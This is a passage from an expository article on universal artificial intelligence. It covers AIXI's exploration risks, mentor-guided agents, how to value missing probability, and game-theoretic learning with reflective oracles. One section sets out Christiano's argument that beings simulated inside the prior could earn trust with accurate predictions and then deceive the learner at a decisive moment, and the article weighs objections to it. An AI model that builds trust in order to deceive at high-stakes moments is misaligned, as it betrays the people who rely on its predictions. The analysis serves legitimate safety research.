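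Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous ten times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has observed so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent would miss those rewards, which contradicts its guarantee, so it must try again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is about 0.7%.

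AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, an agent can take a safe action with reward 1/2, or a risky action with reward 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is an even chance that this step never comes. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 per step, so the agent explores. If the risky action still gives no reward at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe 1/2, so the agent stops trying the risky action and never discovers a change that comes at step 200.

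Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the share of time it hands over control tends to zero. Relying on a trustworthy mentor avoids reckless exploration, but Mentee isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor, so it may never leave if the mentor in the opening example always stays.

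### What an agent should make of missing probability

The probability that M leaves unassigned hardly matters for prediction, because normalising doesn't change the bets. But an agent has to compare actions, and some may leave more probability unassigned than others.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half of action 2's probability is missing each time. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 has value 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how the missing half is interpreted.

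| Meaning of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent dies and receives nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| Anything might happen, so assume the worst; possible rewards are 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Anything might happen, so assume the worst; possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| It means nothing, so normalise | 1 | 2 |

The standard definition of AIXI's expected reward matches the first row. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The missing probability comes from programs that stop printing, so they find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, each assigning the missing part differently. They use the *Choquet integral*, which takes the lowest expected value in that set.

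If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, assuming the worst provably gives the same values as assuming death, since the worst continuation gives no reward from then on. The second and third rows show that adding a reward of 0 to the list of possibilities reverses the agent's choice, even if no action ever yields that reward. Under the death interpretation, the scale of the rewards also matters, because an agent whose rewards are all negative would prefer to die and receive 0.

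The worst-case rule has the technical advantage that a program can approach its values from below for a wider range of goals. But Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise. The agent can't settle the question by observation, because it observes nothing after it dies.

### One error at the wrong moment

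The limit on total error counts all errors equally. If no error can cost more than $100, a limit of 20.8 errors also limits the total cost to $2,080. If a single error can cost any amount, the total cost has no limit.

The number of errors an agent makes doesn't determine how much reward it loses. In another of Leike and colleagues' examples, one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the agent presses the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It never stops making mistakes, but it loses only 20 units of reward in the first million steps. An agent that steps into a trap just once can lose the reward from every later step.

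AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings inside some of M's hypotheses might exploit this. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. Such beings could work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with a universal prior, and that their universe is among its hypotheses. If they controlled the part of their universe that the program prints, they could make it print accurate predictions for a long time to keep its weight high, then a false one when it would influence a decision in their favour.

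Such a program is like the rival that matches 01010101 and then breaks the pattern, but it may not need extra bits to specify when the break comes, because the simulated beings can work out which moment is the most important.

The beings' program would still have to compete with one that simulates the real source of the data. Both need bits to specify the laws of a universe and to pick out the right data within it. Christiano argues that the beings would choose to imitate only data that matter to important decisions, which could make their program shorter. If it is ten bits shorter, the learner gives it about 1,000 times as much weight as the accurate program, and at the decisive moment assigns the true observation a probability of about one in a thousand. The learner loses ten bits, rules out the beings' program and predicts well from then on. Every theorem about total error still holds,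 but the decision may be irreversible.

The argument is weakest in its comparison of program lengths, because nobody can calculate either length and the answer may differ between universal machines. The beings would also have to predict almost as well as the honest program for the whole history. If they lost a thousandth of a bit more per symbol, their program's weight relative to the honest one would fall by a factor of 2^1,000 after a million symbols. To avoid this, they might have to simulate the learner's world in detail, which could take enormous computation. That is a stronger objection to the argument when the prior penalises slow programs, which M doesn't.

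Another objection is that different groups of beings would want different things, so their false predictions might largely cancel out. It is also unclear why they would spend resources on influencing a world they cannot otherwise reach. Christiano's defenders can reply that only a few groups need to try. Nobody can run M, so the argument applies directly only to the ideal learner, and it does not settle whether any practical approximation would contain such hypotheses.

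### Learners that predict one another

An agent's environment may include other agents that are trying to predict it. In one such game, Anne and Bob each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. Anne wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each uses Laplace's rule to predict the other's choice and plays the best response to that prediction, choosing 0 if both responses are equally good.

Anne then plays three zeros, seven ones, 11 zeros, 15 ones and so on, while Bob plays one zero, five ones, nine zeros, 13 ones and so on. In both sequences, each run is four longer than the last. These patterns are simple, but each player treats the other as a coin of fixed bias, and neither behaves like one. Anne could predict Bob if she added the hypothesis "my opponent uses Laplace's rule". But she would then play differently, and if Bob made the same change, each would again face an opponent not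 covered by their hypotheses.

A player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives the opponent's actual strategy a positive weight. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, play in a repeated game comes close to an equilibrium, in which no player could do much better by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain about which strategy in the class they face. The computable strategies aren't such a class, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally incomputable. AIXI has the same problem, since its hypotheses are semi-computable and another AIXI is not.

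*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed in 2015, are one answer. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program print a 1 with a probability above one half?", where the program may use random bits and may itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle can answer at random. This blocks the diagonal argument in which a program asks about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle says "yes" half of the time, that program prints a 1 half of the time, so neither answer is wrong. A fixed-point theorem shows that the oracle can answer consistently about all such programs at once.

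In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy. The class also contains the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors cover the whole class. Two such players can therefore each have a grain of truth about the other, meaning that each gives the other's actual strategy positive prior probability. The oracle is incomputable, though a program can approach the answers of some reflective oracles in the limit. There are many reflective oracles, and the construction assumes that all players consult the same one.

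A grain of truth doesn't protect players from dogmatic priors. A Bayesian player who is sure that the opponent will punish any change of strategy may never try one, and so never learn whether the opponent would. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that players who use Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium, even if they start without knowing the rules of the game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, also names Thompson sampling as a way to reduce the harm from bad priors.
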